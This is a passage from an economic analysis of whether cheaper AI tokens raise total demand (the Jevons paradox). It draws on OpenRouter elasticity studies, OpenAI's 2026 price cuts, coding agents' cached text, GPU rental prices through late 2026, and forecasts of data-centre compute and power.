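OpenRouter can also grow by gaining market share. If its share rose from 1% to 2%, its volume would double even if total AI use stayed the same. Its customers are also unusual, in that many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of their tokens in late 2025. Switching models on OpenRouter is easy, so its customers probably react more strongly to price than a large firm that has built its software around one supplier. Elasticity estimates from OpenRouter are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the whole market, at least over short periods.

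Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' spending on access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If the average price per token was flat everywhere, as it was on OpenRouter, the number of tokens also grew about 2.4-fold in those six months.

### Comparing sellers of the same model

The 2025 study by Demirer and colleagues is the most careful attempt to measure how token use responds to price. It uses only open-weight models, because closed models cost nearly the same from every seller. For each seller, model and day, the study relates the number of tokens sold to the seller's price:

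ln(Q) = −ε × ln(P) + b₁ × ln(speed) + b₂ × ln(delay) + b₃ × ln(context) + fixed effects

Q is the seller's daily tokens for that model and P is its price per token sent. Speed is the number of tokens the seller generates per second, delay is the wait before the first token, and context is the longest text the seller accepts. The fixed effects are separate constants for each day, model or seller, and they determine which prices the regression compares.

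| What the regression compares | Elasticity (ε) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models sold on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Sellers of the same model, allowing for market-wide daily changes | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The same, also allowing for each seller's usual popularity and each model's daily changes | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it ignores differences in quality, and the study prefers the third.

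These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 1.11 runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below 1. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response to price comes from a routing rule instead of customers' decisions. Heavy use probably also slows sellers down, which would explain why faster sellers sold slightly fewer tokens in the preferred regression, but leaving out speed and the other performance measures barely changed the price estimates.

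The elasticity for the whole market should be well below 1.11, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two sellers each sell 100 tokens, and one cuts its price by 10% and sells 112. If 7 of the 12 extra tokens came from the rival, only 5 are new use. If both sellers cut their prices by 10%, customers have no reason to switch, so each seller sells about 105 tokens and the market's elasticity is less than 0.5. The first seller's revenue rises by about 1% if it cuts alone, but both sellers lose about 5% of their revenue if the other follows.

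Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, because firms take time to decide whether to use language models and for what, and the study's method can't detect that slower response. Its fixed effects for each model on each day remove anything that affects all sellers of that model at once, including any growth in use caused by a general fall in prices.

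The study also looked at how use of other models changed in the 20 days or so around a major release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, came out the same month and seems to have added tokens without reducing use of other leading models. Most releases left no visible jump in total use, with the exception of Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI.

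### Comparing all models at once

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) finds a far lower elasticity in OpenRouter's own records. It plots each model's average cost per token, after discounts for repeated text, against its total use. Across models, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.05 to 0.07. The paper calls demand inelastic overall.

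This comparison has the same weakness as Demirer and colleagues' 0.55, and the problem is probably worse here. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94 per million tokens, 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 15 cents, and customers used it about 1.4 times as much. They were paying for a better model, so the low figure is very weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic cut the price of Claude.

Aubakirova and colleagues show that a low price isn't enough to attract use. IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro cost less than 4 cents per million tokens, and customers used it less than a thousandth as much as Claude Sonnet 4. The study also finds some signs of a Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models such as Gemini Flash, which developers built into many products as prices fell. Aubakirova and colleagues do not test whether the lower prices caused the growth in use, and they expect customers to become more sensitive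 to price as models become more alike.

### OpenAI's summer discounts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were closer to an experiment. On 9 July it launched three GPT-5.6 models, named Sol, Terra and Luna from most to least expensive. On 27 July it began offering Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter. Three days later it cut the list price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%, which brought the combined discounts to 90% and 60%. The half-price offer ended on 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the offer with average daily use from 8 to 26 July.

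| | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Original price per million tokens, sent / generated | $1.00 / $6.00 | $2.50 / $15.00 |
| List price from 30 July | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2.00 / $12.00 |
| Price with the OpenRouter offer | $0.10 / $0.60 | $1.00 / $6.00 |
| Tokens | × 13.8 | × 5.6 |
| Spending at the full discount | × 1.4 | × 2.2 |
| Implied elasticity | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The spending figures assume that the full discount applied for all 19 days, but both models were only half price for the first three. If customers used Luna equally every day, spending on it rose about 2.25-fold, though they probably used it less before the list price fell.

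The discounts clearly raised use of the discounted models. Use of a new model often grows in its first weeks at any price, and Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the offer began. But use of Sol, which came out on the same day and initially kept its full price, rose only 11%, from 71.2 billion to 79.1 billion tokens a day. When OpenAI halved Sol's price on 17 August, its use jumped immediately.

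It is much less clear that they increased AI use. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens, a gain of 7.1 percentage points. Models from other companies lost 5.3 points, about three quarters of that gain, and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Shares add up to 100%, so some other model would have lost share even if every Terra and Luna token were new use. Use of other companies' models rose gently in absolute terms, so customers can't simply have moved a fixed amount of work from those models to Terra and Luna.

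OpenRouter doesn't give total volumes, but its shares and growth rates imply that total use of the platform rose by between 6% and a third. At the platform's average growth rate between January and October, about 43% a month, use would have risen by about 25% over the 19 days between the midpoints of the two periods. The discounts may therefore have added many tokens to the total or hardly any. Some of the extra tokens could have come from customers who normally buy directly from OpenAI, since the half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter.

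Use after the offer is also hard to interpret. From 15 to 20 August, daily use of Terra and Luna was 38% higher than during the offer, although the price had doubled. Even after the doubling, Luna cost 80% less than it had in July. Only about 32% of the more than 100,000 customers who had tried the models were still using them. In a post on X, OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mostly to a few very large customers.

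OpenRouter's article uses the term "Jevons paradox" in its title. Spending on the two discounted models rose, which meets the definition for those products. To meet it for the whole market, spending would have to rise after subtracting what customers stopped spending elsewhere, and the article does not report whether it did. Demand for one product can easily have an elasticity above 1 when demand across the market does not, so each seller has a reason to cut prices even if all of them end up with less revenue. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes this kind of competition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that summer at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model.

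The cause of a price cut matters for hardware, as it did when Amazon cut its server prices. OpenAI attributes the lower list prices to efficiency. Engineers working with Sol rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut serving costs by 20%, and other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Together, these two gains would lower the cost by about 30%. Most of Luna's 80% price cut must have come from earlier improvements, which OpenAI also mentions, or from a smaller profit margin, which would leave the computation per token unchanged.

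### Coding agents and repeated text

Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late that year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The average prompt grew about fourfold, to more than 6,000 tokens, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. Much of this growth came from agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests.

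OpenRouter estimates that agents sent 19% of its tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. To identify agents, it sorts customers' access keys by how often they call software tools, how many turns each conversation has, and how quickly requests follow one another. If those monthly shares are applied to the weekly totals, agents' use rose about 190-fold over the year and all other use about 12-fold, so agents account for about 80% of the growth. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) reports 3.13 quadrillion tokens in 209 billion requests over the whole year, an average of about 15,000 tokens per request, compared with about 5,400 in late 2025.

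An agent uses so many tokens because it sends everything it has read and done so far back to the model at each step. Suppose it starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and adds 1,000 tokens per step, of which the model writes 200. After 50 steps, it has sent 2.2 million tokens, of which only 69,000 were new, and the model has generated 10,000.

The job costs about 7 cents at Luna's list price, with a 90% discount on repeated text, and would have cost about $67 at GPT-4's launch price in 2023. But GPT-4 could accept at most 32,000 tokens at a time, so it could not have finished the job, and it would probably have made too many mistakes. Agents became affordable because token prices fell, but they also needed better models to be useful. As with the neural networks of 2012, the record doesn't show how much of the growth lower prices alone would have caused.

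In its announcement of the price cut, OpenAI quotes the president of Replit, a company that makes coding tools, as saying that Luna's price allowed uses the company hadn't expected to be possible for a long time. A quotation in such an announcement is weak evidence, but the calculations above make the claim believable.

Repeated text also distorts statistics on average token prices. In September 2026, just under 90% of agents' tokens were repeated text that sellers had already processed and stored, up from about 60% in January, according to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026). Around 1% were generated by the models. Suppose new text costs $1 per million tokens, repeated text 10 cents and generated text $5, and that generated text was also 1% of the total in January. The average price of agents' tokens would then have fallen 52%, from 50 cents per million in January to 24 cents in September,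 without any change in the price list.

The average price on OpenRouter therefore fell partly because agents repeated more text and replaced people as the main users. People's tokens cost more on average, since about 12% of them are generated text. A 44-fold rise in paid tokens does not mean 44 times as much computation, because a model can process repeated text with much less calculation by reusing stored results. Spending, which rose 7.6-fold over the same period, is probably a better guide, though it also depends on how profit margins changed.

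### Firms that limited their AI bills

In early 2026 some companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, and Meta and Amazon had leaderboards. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. But according to Rogelberg, Uber spent its AI budget for the year in the first four months, largely because its engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it has since capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code.

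Other firms made a cheaper model the default for their staff. Among Ramp's customers, the share of use going to the most capable models fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. The 1% of firms that spend the most on AI provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. These firms cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but still spent about $7,200 per employee per month, roughly a third of Huang's target.

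From the start of August to early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid also fell, by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. If the top spenders saw price falls in that range, their tokens per employee rose 15% to 45% while their spending fell. The implied elasticity of demand is about 0.6 to 0.8. These figures cover only one month, and the price partly depends on the budgets, because a firm that moves its staff to a cheaper model lowers its own average price.

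Anyone who has reached a spending cap has a fixed budget, so their elasticity is exactly 1. Staff below the cap can still spend more, and a firm can raise the cap if it thinks the tokens are worth it.

Spending on OpenRouter kept growing for much of 2026, but its response to lower prices weakened. EconoTimes reports a measure of price elasticity that stood at 5.5 for April to June but at only 1.2 for the period from October to 16 November. The second-quarter figure is too high to be a response to price alone and probably reflects the spread of agents. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% while spending did not grow, which implies an average price drop of about 28% and an elasticity of about 1.

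## AI chip demand put to the test, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 investors were already arguing about whether cheaper AI means more chip purchases or fewer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a reasoning model called R1 that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests and cost $2.19 per million generated tokens, compared with $60 for o1. DeepSeek had also reported that the model R1 was built on took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, which comes to $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure left out the research before the final training run, but many investors concluded that AI developers would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value.

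Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded on X with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would skyrocket as it became more efficient.

DeepSeek had lowered h, the computation that each request needs, in the formula for total computation, H = A × h^(1−ε) × r^(−ε). If h falls by 90% and nothing else changes, total computation falls to 32% of its old level at an elasticity (ε) of 0.5 and rises to 316% at an elasticity of 1.5. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares were in effect betting that the elasticity was below 1, and Nadella that it was above 1.

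Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew from $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 to $62.3 billion in the same quarter a year later. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta began 2025 with plans to spend about $240 billion together on capital projects, and by October they had raised that to about $290 billion. For 2026 those three and Microsoft planned to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure, according to Parameter, a financial news site. Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expected the company to be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027 despite spending $220 billion in 2026.

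The investors who sold were wrong about chip sales, but that doesn't prove Nadella's explanation that lower prices raised demand. Buyers had ordered many of the chips delivered in 2025 before DeepSeek became famous. Reasoning models such as R1 also write long intermediate steps, so they can need more computation per request even when each token takes little. Coding agents, which spread quickly from late 2025, also increased demand. Nobody has separated these causes from the effect of lower prices.

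### Rents fell in 2025 and rose in 2026

GPU rents show sooner than chip sales whether demand is outrunning supply, but published rents can measure different things. A list price is what a cloud company posts on its website. A transaction price is what customers paid for completed rentals, most of them short. A contract rent is what a customer negotiates in private for a term of months or years.

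SemiAnalysis has the longest consistent record of rental prices for Nvidia's H100. The on-demand and contract columns show the middle half of market prices, in dollars per GPU per hour.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
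| December 2025 | 2.81 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The one-year rent hardly moved in the months after the DeepSeek sell-off. It then fell gradually, and by October 2025 the midpoint was $1.70, 15% below its level at the end of 2024. By March 2026 the midpoint had risen 38% to $2.35, although most people in the market had expected the H100 to keep getting cheaper as Nvidia delivered its newer Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300.

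The composite index did not reflect any of the rise. It was $2.84 in October and $2.80 in March, probably because it gives the most weight to hyperscalers, whose posted prices seldom change. The on-demand price range also stayed the same until there was nothing left to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that sellers of on-demand GPUs usually hold their price fixed and let utilization vary, so in a shortage the GPUs sell out before prices rise.

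List prices rose later. Amazon raised the price of a server with eight H200s, the H100's successor, by 15%, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a lender's blog post. In July, Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of its most powerful GPUs by 20%, according to ARPU, a newsletter. On 1 October, Nebius, one of the largest neoclouds, raised its on-demand rates by about 17% for the H100 and 21% for the B300, according to Kavout's *Why are NVIDIA H100 GPU rental prices surging by 40%*.

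The best public record for the summer and autumn is from Ornn, which publishes indexes of completed rentals. Its H100 price rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 on 7 September, according to the Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips were turning to the H100, which Nvidia had launched four years earlier.

Measures of H100 rental prices still disagreed. In mid-October one index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Because the advertised rate was 29% higher, anyone who compares a list price from one month with a transaction price from another can mistake the gap between the two measures for a boom or a crash.

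### Who could get GPUs

By March 2026 it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI companies find GPUs, tried to find just 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some of the largest neoclouds no longer rented out single servers, and some customers bid $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's spot market.

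Large AI developers secured capacity first, through contracts of four or five years. These were often for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (the B300 sold with Nvidia's own CPU). The developers also renewed their leases on older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

According to SemiAnalysis, lenders still wanted a customer with a strong credit rating or a hyperscaler's guarantee behind each project. A neocloud would therefore struggle to borrow against a series of one-year leases to start-ups, even at high rents.

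Smaller firms had to commit to more than they wanted. In March, a one-year contract for 64 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour would have cost a start-up $1.3 million, with about $330,000 due in advance. Sellers could ask for longer terms and larger prepayments, and small developers increasingly agreed to contracts of more than four years. Buyers who commit in advance usually get a discount, but some firms paid more than the current on-demand rate to lock in future capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

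Others sublet from renters who had split up their clusters, or used older chips. Many probably stopped looking for GPUs and paid by the token instead. Revenue grew very fast and margins widened in May at companies that serve open-weight models, such as Fireworks and Baseten, according to SemiAnalysis. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has counted how many of their customers would have preferred to rent a GPU. But the shortage clearly weakened one of the main attractions of the early cloud. Start-ups in 2026 often could not get eight servers, whereas a start-up in 2008 could get thousands in a week with a credit card.

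### How rents rose while tokens got cheaper

Between 26 August and late November, Ornn's B200 rental price rose 48%, while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to 75 cents per million. SpaceX资讯 (2026) reposted the Chinese news report containing these figures in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

A token's cost is a GPU's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it generates in an hour, so a more productive GPU can rent for more and still make tokens cheaper. Suppose an older chip rents for $2 an hour and generates a million tokens in that time, while a newer one rents for $7 and generates ten million. The cost per million tokens falls from $2 to 70 cents. SemiAnalysis wrote in May that Blackwell chips could generate 30 times as many tokens per second on leading models as the previous generation had a year earlier. That figure probably describes the most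 favourable cases, and it includes gains from better software, but a much smaller gain would outweigh the rise in rents.

Efficiency can't easily explain the whole gap in the autumn, though. If Anthropic had paid the higher B200 rent and kept its margin constant, it would have had to cut computation per token by about 65% in three months. Part of the fall probably came from agents' growing use of repeated text, which is billed at a discount. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, also blames cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Large developers can afford such a war for a while because they rent much of their capacity on long contracts signed before rents rose.

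Supply was also slow to respond. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for the two main kinds of server memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their parts costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because the expected return had shrunk, which kept GPUs off the market and pushed GPU rental prices up further.

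Part of the rise in rents therefore came from more expensive hardware. But the number of GPUs in use grew while rents rose, so demand must have grown too. If the supply of GPU-hours doubled while rents rose 38%, then at an elasticity of 0.5, the higher rent alone would have cut the GPU-hours customers wanted by 15%, so demand at an unchanged rent must have grown about 2.4-fold. At an elasticity of 1.5, it must have grown 3.2-fold.

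Cheaper hardware can't explain this growth, because hardware prices did not fall. TrendForce cites a Chinese supplier who said an H200 system that sold for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. Export controls make chips scarce in China, so prices elsewhere may have risen less. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented GPUs, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack.

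Cheaper tokens may well have caused some of the growth. That would be the effect Nadella had in mind, where more efficient software raises demand for GPUs. The rents are consistent with this, but they would look the same if better agents had attracted the new users at the old token price.

### The turn in November

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told its clients that it saw signs of a broader cooling in GPU prices. Its main example was SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the data centres behind his AI models. SpaceX rents GPUs to Anthropic, Google and others on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

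SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Small customers now paid about the same as Anthropic and Google, with no premium for scarcity. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current transaction price.

Ornn's index was falling too. The peaks in this table are worked out from the percentage falls in the Chinese report.

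| Chip | 7 September | Autumn peak | 23 November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | $7.77 (11 November) | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.95 (8 November) | $9.07 | 9% |
| B300 | – | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after these falls, an H200 cost 43% more than in early September and a B200 cost 34% more.

Around the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Another article in The Information, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, cited brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload capacity they had rented.

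### Over-commitment, export rules and new supply

The start-ups offloading capacity may have rented too much. A firm that expects a shortage has good reason to sign early and for longer than it needs, and when many firms do so, their orders exaggerate demand. The spare capacity appears once the orders are delivered, as it did in 2024. Over-ordering explains the subletting well, but not Anthropic's decision, since Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice and gave up only older chips. A developer replacing old chips with new ones would also give up the older ones.

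New US export rules also freed up some GPUs. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had already begun requiring overseas cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese customers. Haslam (2026) reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that the US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November restricting Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips. After a grace period that ends in February, the rule requires data centres outside China to get a licence before renting a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

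虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a Chinese article on the rule, cites an estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia. It also reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million lease on B300s in Indonesia. Some suppliers then went further than the rule and told neoclouds they would sell them no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

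Estimates of the capacity available to new tenants range from 300 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, or about 140,000 to 480,000 chips at the GB300's power use. That is enough to affect rents, but the timing fits only partly. B300 rents peaked in mid-October, a month before the rule. B200 and H200 rents peaked within days of the first reports about Nvidia's quota, when sellers could already have been looking for other customers.

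Some buyers may have been waiting for Rubin. A firm that signs a three-year lease on a Blackwell chip in November could be stuck with it when a better one arrives a few months later. SpaceX, which expects large deliveries of new chips in 2027 and rents mostly on short terms, had a strong reason to fill its existing machines before then. In the last week of November, the B300's rental price fell another 5.7%, to $10.85, while prices for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B300 is the closest substitute for Rubin of the four, so its fall is consistent with buyers waiting, but new deliveries of Blackwell chips would also push down B300 rents first.

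Demand may have slowed, which would worry chipmakers. American firms that use Ramp to manage their spending increased their total spending on tokens by 42% in July, but by only 1.5% over August and September combined and 1.65% in October. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said the Jevons paradox no longer held, because much office work doesn't need a smarter model and a lower price creates little new demand once a model is good enough.

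But GPU rents rose fastest in those same months. One reason is that rents depend on how much computation people use, which can grow while spending stalls if sellers cut their margins. Ramp's figures also don't cover consumers, foreign firms or the training of new models, and they later improved. In the week to 15 November, spending was 12% higher than a month before, use was up 27% and the average price was down 11%, to 45 cents per million tokens. On another measure, paid token use grew 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose 8%, compared with 40% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026).

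Stagnant spending would still affect chipmakers eventually, because AI companies pay their rent out of revenue or borrowed money. Borrowing was already getting harder. In late November the bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, were at record lows, and the finance arm of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it would not lend to specialist AI cloud start-ups. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). Chip sales that depend on the seller's guarantee are weaker evidence of what users want. If rents fall far enough, Nvidia would share the loss, whereas the owners of the fibre networks had to bear theirs alone.

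The same article raises another explanation for unsold servers, that Nvidia may be shipping chips faster than companies can build data centres to house them. Servers could then pile up in warehouses while users still wanted more computation.

### Early December

The companies that track rents mostly denied that demand had weakened. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article summarizing a TechCrunch report, quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw only a one-time dip in on-demand rents after the export rule. The head of research at Silicon Data, another index company, saw no effect on demand. Ornn put the B200's rent at $8.92, up 40% in three months, and SemiAnalysis put it at $6.62, up 20%. The SemiAnalysis figure appears to continue the composite index that stood at $3.68 in April, which would make the rise since then 80%. All of these companies sell data or broker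 deals in the GPU market, so they benefit from confidence in it, though their published prices support their claim that demand held up.

According to the Chinese article, a cloud company needs nine months to recover the cost of a chip. At Ornn's price, a B200 rented continuously earns about $58,600 in that time. Most owners earn less because they signed contracts at lower rents, and the calculation leaves out idle time and probably electricity. But a return near that level still attracts a lot of construction.

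On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次"环比下跌"，需求崩了吗？* (2026) summarises the report's explanation in Chinese. For most of 2026, AI developers and hyperscalers had reserved nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, so there were few shorter deals and their prices were distorted. Suppliers were now offering capacity for 2027. An Nvidia programme with several neoclouds was adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts, partly for short rentals. Buyers could book up to 20,000 GB300s from February and negotiate the price.

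On this reading, rents fell because supply caught up with some of the demand. Lower rents should allow small developers to get the capacity they could not get in the spring, and their response would be the first real evidence in two years of how much more computation customers buy when GPUs get cheaper. It is too early to see that response in the figures.

Musk replied on X that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs without very fast connections, but still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so it gains if people believe this. But Musk also wanted to rent GPUs from other companies to answer users' questions to Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, so that SpaceX could use its own Colossus 2 data centre mainly for training. The offer covered only GB300s that were already running.

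## Forecasts of AI compute demand and their assumptions about price

Companies that build chip factories and data centres commit money years before anyone uses the capacity, so they depend on forecasts. Most forecasts of AI compute extend recent growth in shipments or spending. Some forecasters mention that AI is getting cheaper, but none of those covered here publishes a price elasticity, so readers can only infer how strongly they expect customers to respond to lower prices.

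### Expected growth to 2030

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that data centres worldwide will use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, which is growth of 15% a year. The projection is based on expected server shipments, the power each server draws and how heavily operators use it, and does not use prices directly. For 2035, the main case is 1,200 TWh, with a range from about 700 TWh if AI spreads slowly to 1,700 TWh if it spreads fast. If hardware and software become more efficient than expected, use in 2035 is about 970 TWh instead of 1,200 TWh. The agency holds demand for AI services fixed in that case, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of zero and no rebound.

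Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report projected that US data centres would use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028, up from 176 TWh in 2023, which is growth of 13% to 27% a year. The range is wide mainly because it was uncertain how many GPUs suppliers would ship and how hard operators would run them. The report did not model prices.

The consultancy McKinsey projects that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 and require almost $7 trillion of investment, according to The Information. In *The cost of compute* (2025), McKinsey expected that efficient models such as DeepSeek's would not reduce the need for hardware, because developers would use up the savings on more experiments and training. That implies a rebound of about 100%, or an elasticity of 1.

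In June 2026 the bank JPMorgan estimated that suppliers shipped 10.1 million new AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to an article that Parekh quotes. Shipments would therefore grow 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027. Deloitte, a consultancy, expects fewer than 20 million generative-AI chips to bring in close to $500 billion in 2026, or at least $25,000 each. It also reports that Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, expects the market for AI accelerator chips in data centres to reach $1 trillion by 2030. If both figures cover the same products, sales would grow only 19% a year from 2026 to 2030.

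In September 2026 JPMorgan's analysts forecast that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX would rise from $443 billion in 2025 to $933 billion in 2026 and $1.58 trillion in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. These analysts were the most explicit about price. They argued that cheap open-weight models help chip demand, because long-run falls of 80% to 90% in the cost of a token spread AI to more industries and make new products possible. Their argument holds only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 or demand grows so much for other reasons that the elasticity hardly matters, and they don't say which they assume.

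The research group Epoch AI forecasts computing power instead of chips. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined power of about 20 million H100s, three times as much as a year earlier, and expects similar growth in 2026. Hyperscalers were raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. Together these imply growth of 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), at the lower end of Epoch AI's range of two to three times. This calculation includes the price of hardware but not the price of tokens.

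Forecasts for the same year can differ widely because they count different things. The table adds two forecasts to the figures above, one from TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* and one of data-centre power from *Cloud DC Capex Tide Continues to Rise in 2026/27*, by the JPMorgan analyst Chatterjee (2026).

| What the forecast counts | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-centre power in North America (Chatterjee) | 29% |
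| AI servers shipped (TrendForce) | 30.5% |
| AI chips shipped (JPMorgan, June) | 61% |
| Capital spending of seven firms (JPMorgan, September) | 110% |
| Installed AI computing power (Epoch AI) | about 200% |

These forecasts can all be right because new chips do more calculation than old ones, servers can hold more of them, and capital spending also pays for buildings and more expensive memory.

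Computing power may be the wrong measure of what customers can get. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity of installed chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Demand for agents' work would have had to grow 4.6-fold to keep the same share of that capacity in use.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

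In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within ten years. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley checked the 8% figure and found it about eight times too high, largely because Huber and Mills had assumed far too much power per machine. By 2010 US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity, and adding PCs and network equipment does not bring the total anywhere near half.

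The laboratory later made the opposite mistake, projecting in 2016 that electricity use by US data centres would grow 4% between 2014 and 2020. By its later figures, use rose about 27% between 2014 and 2018 alone, as efficiency gains slowed and GPU servers arrived.

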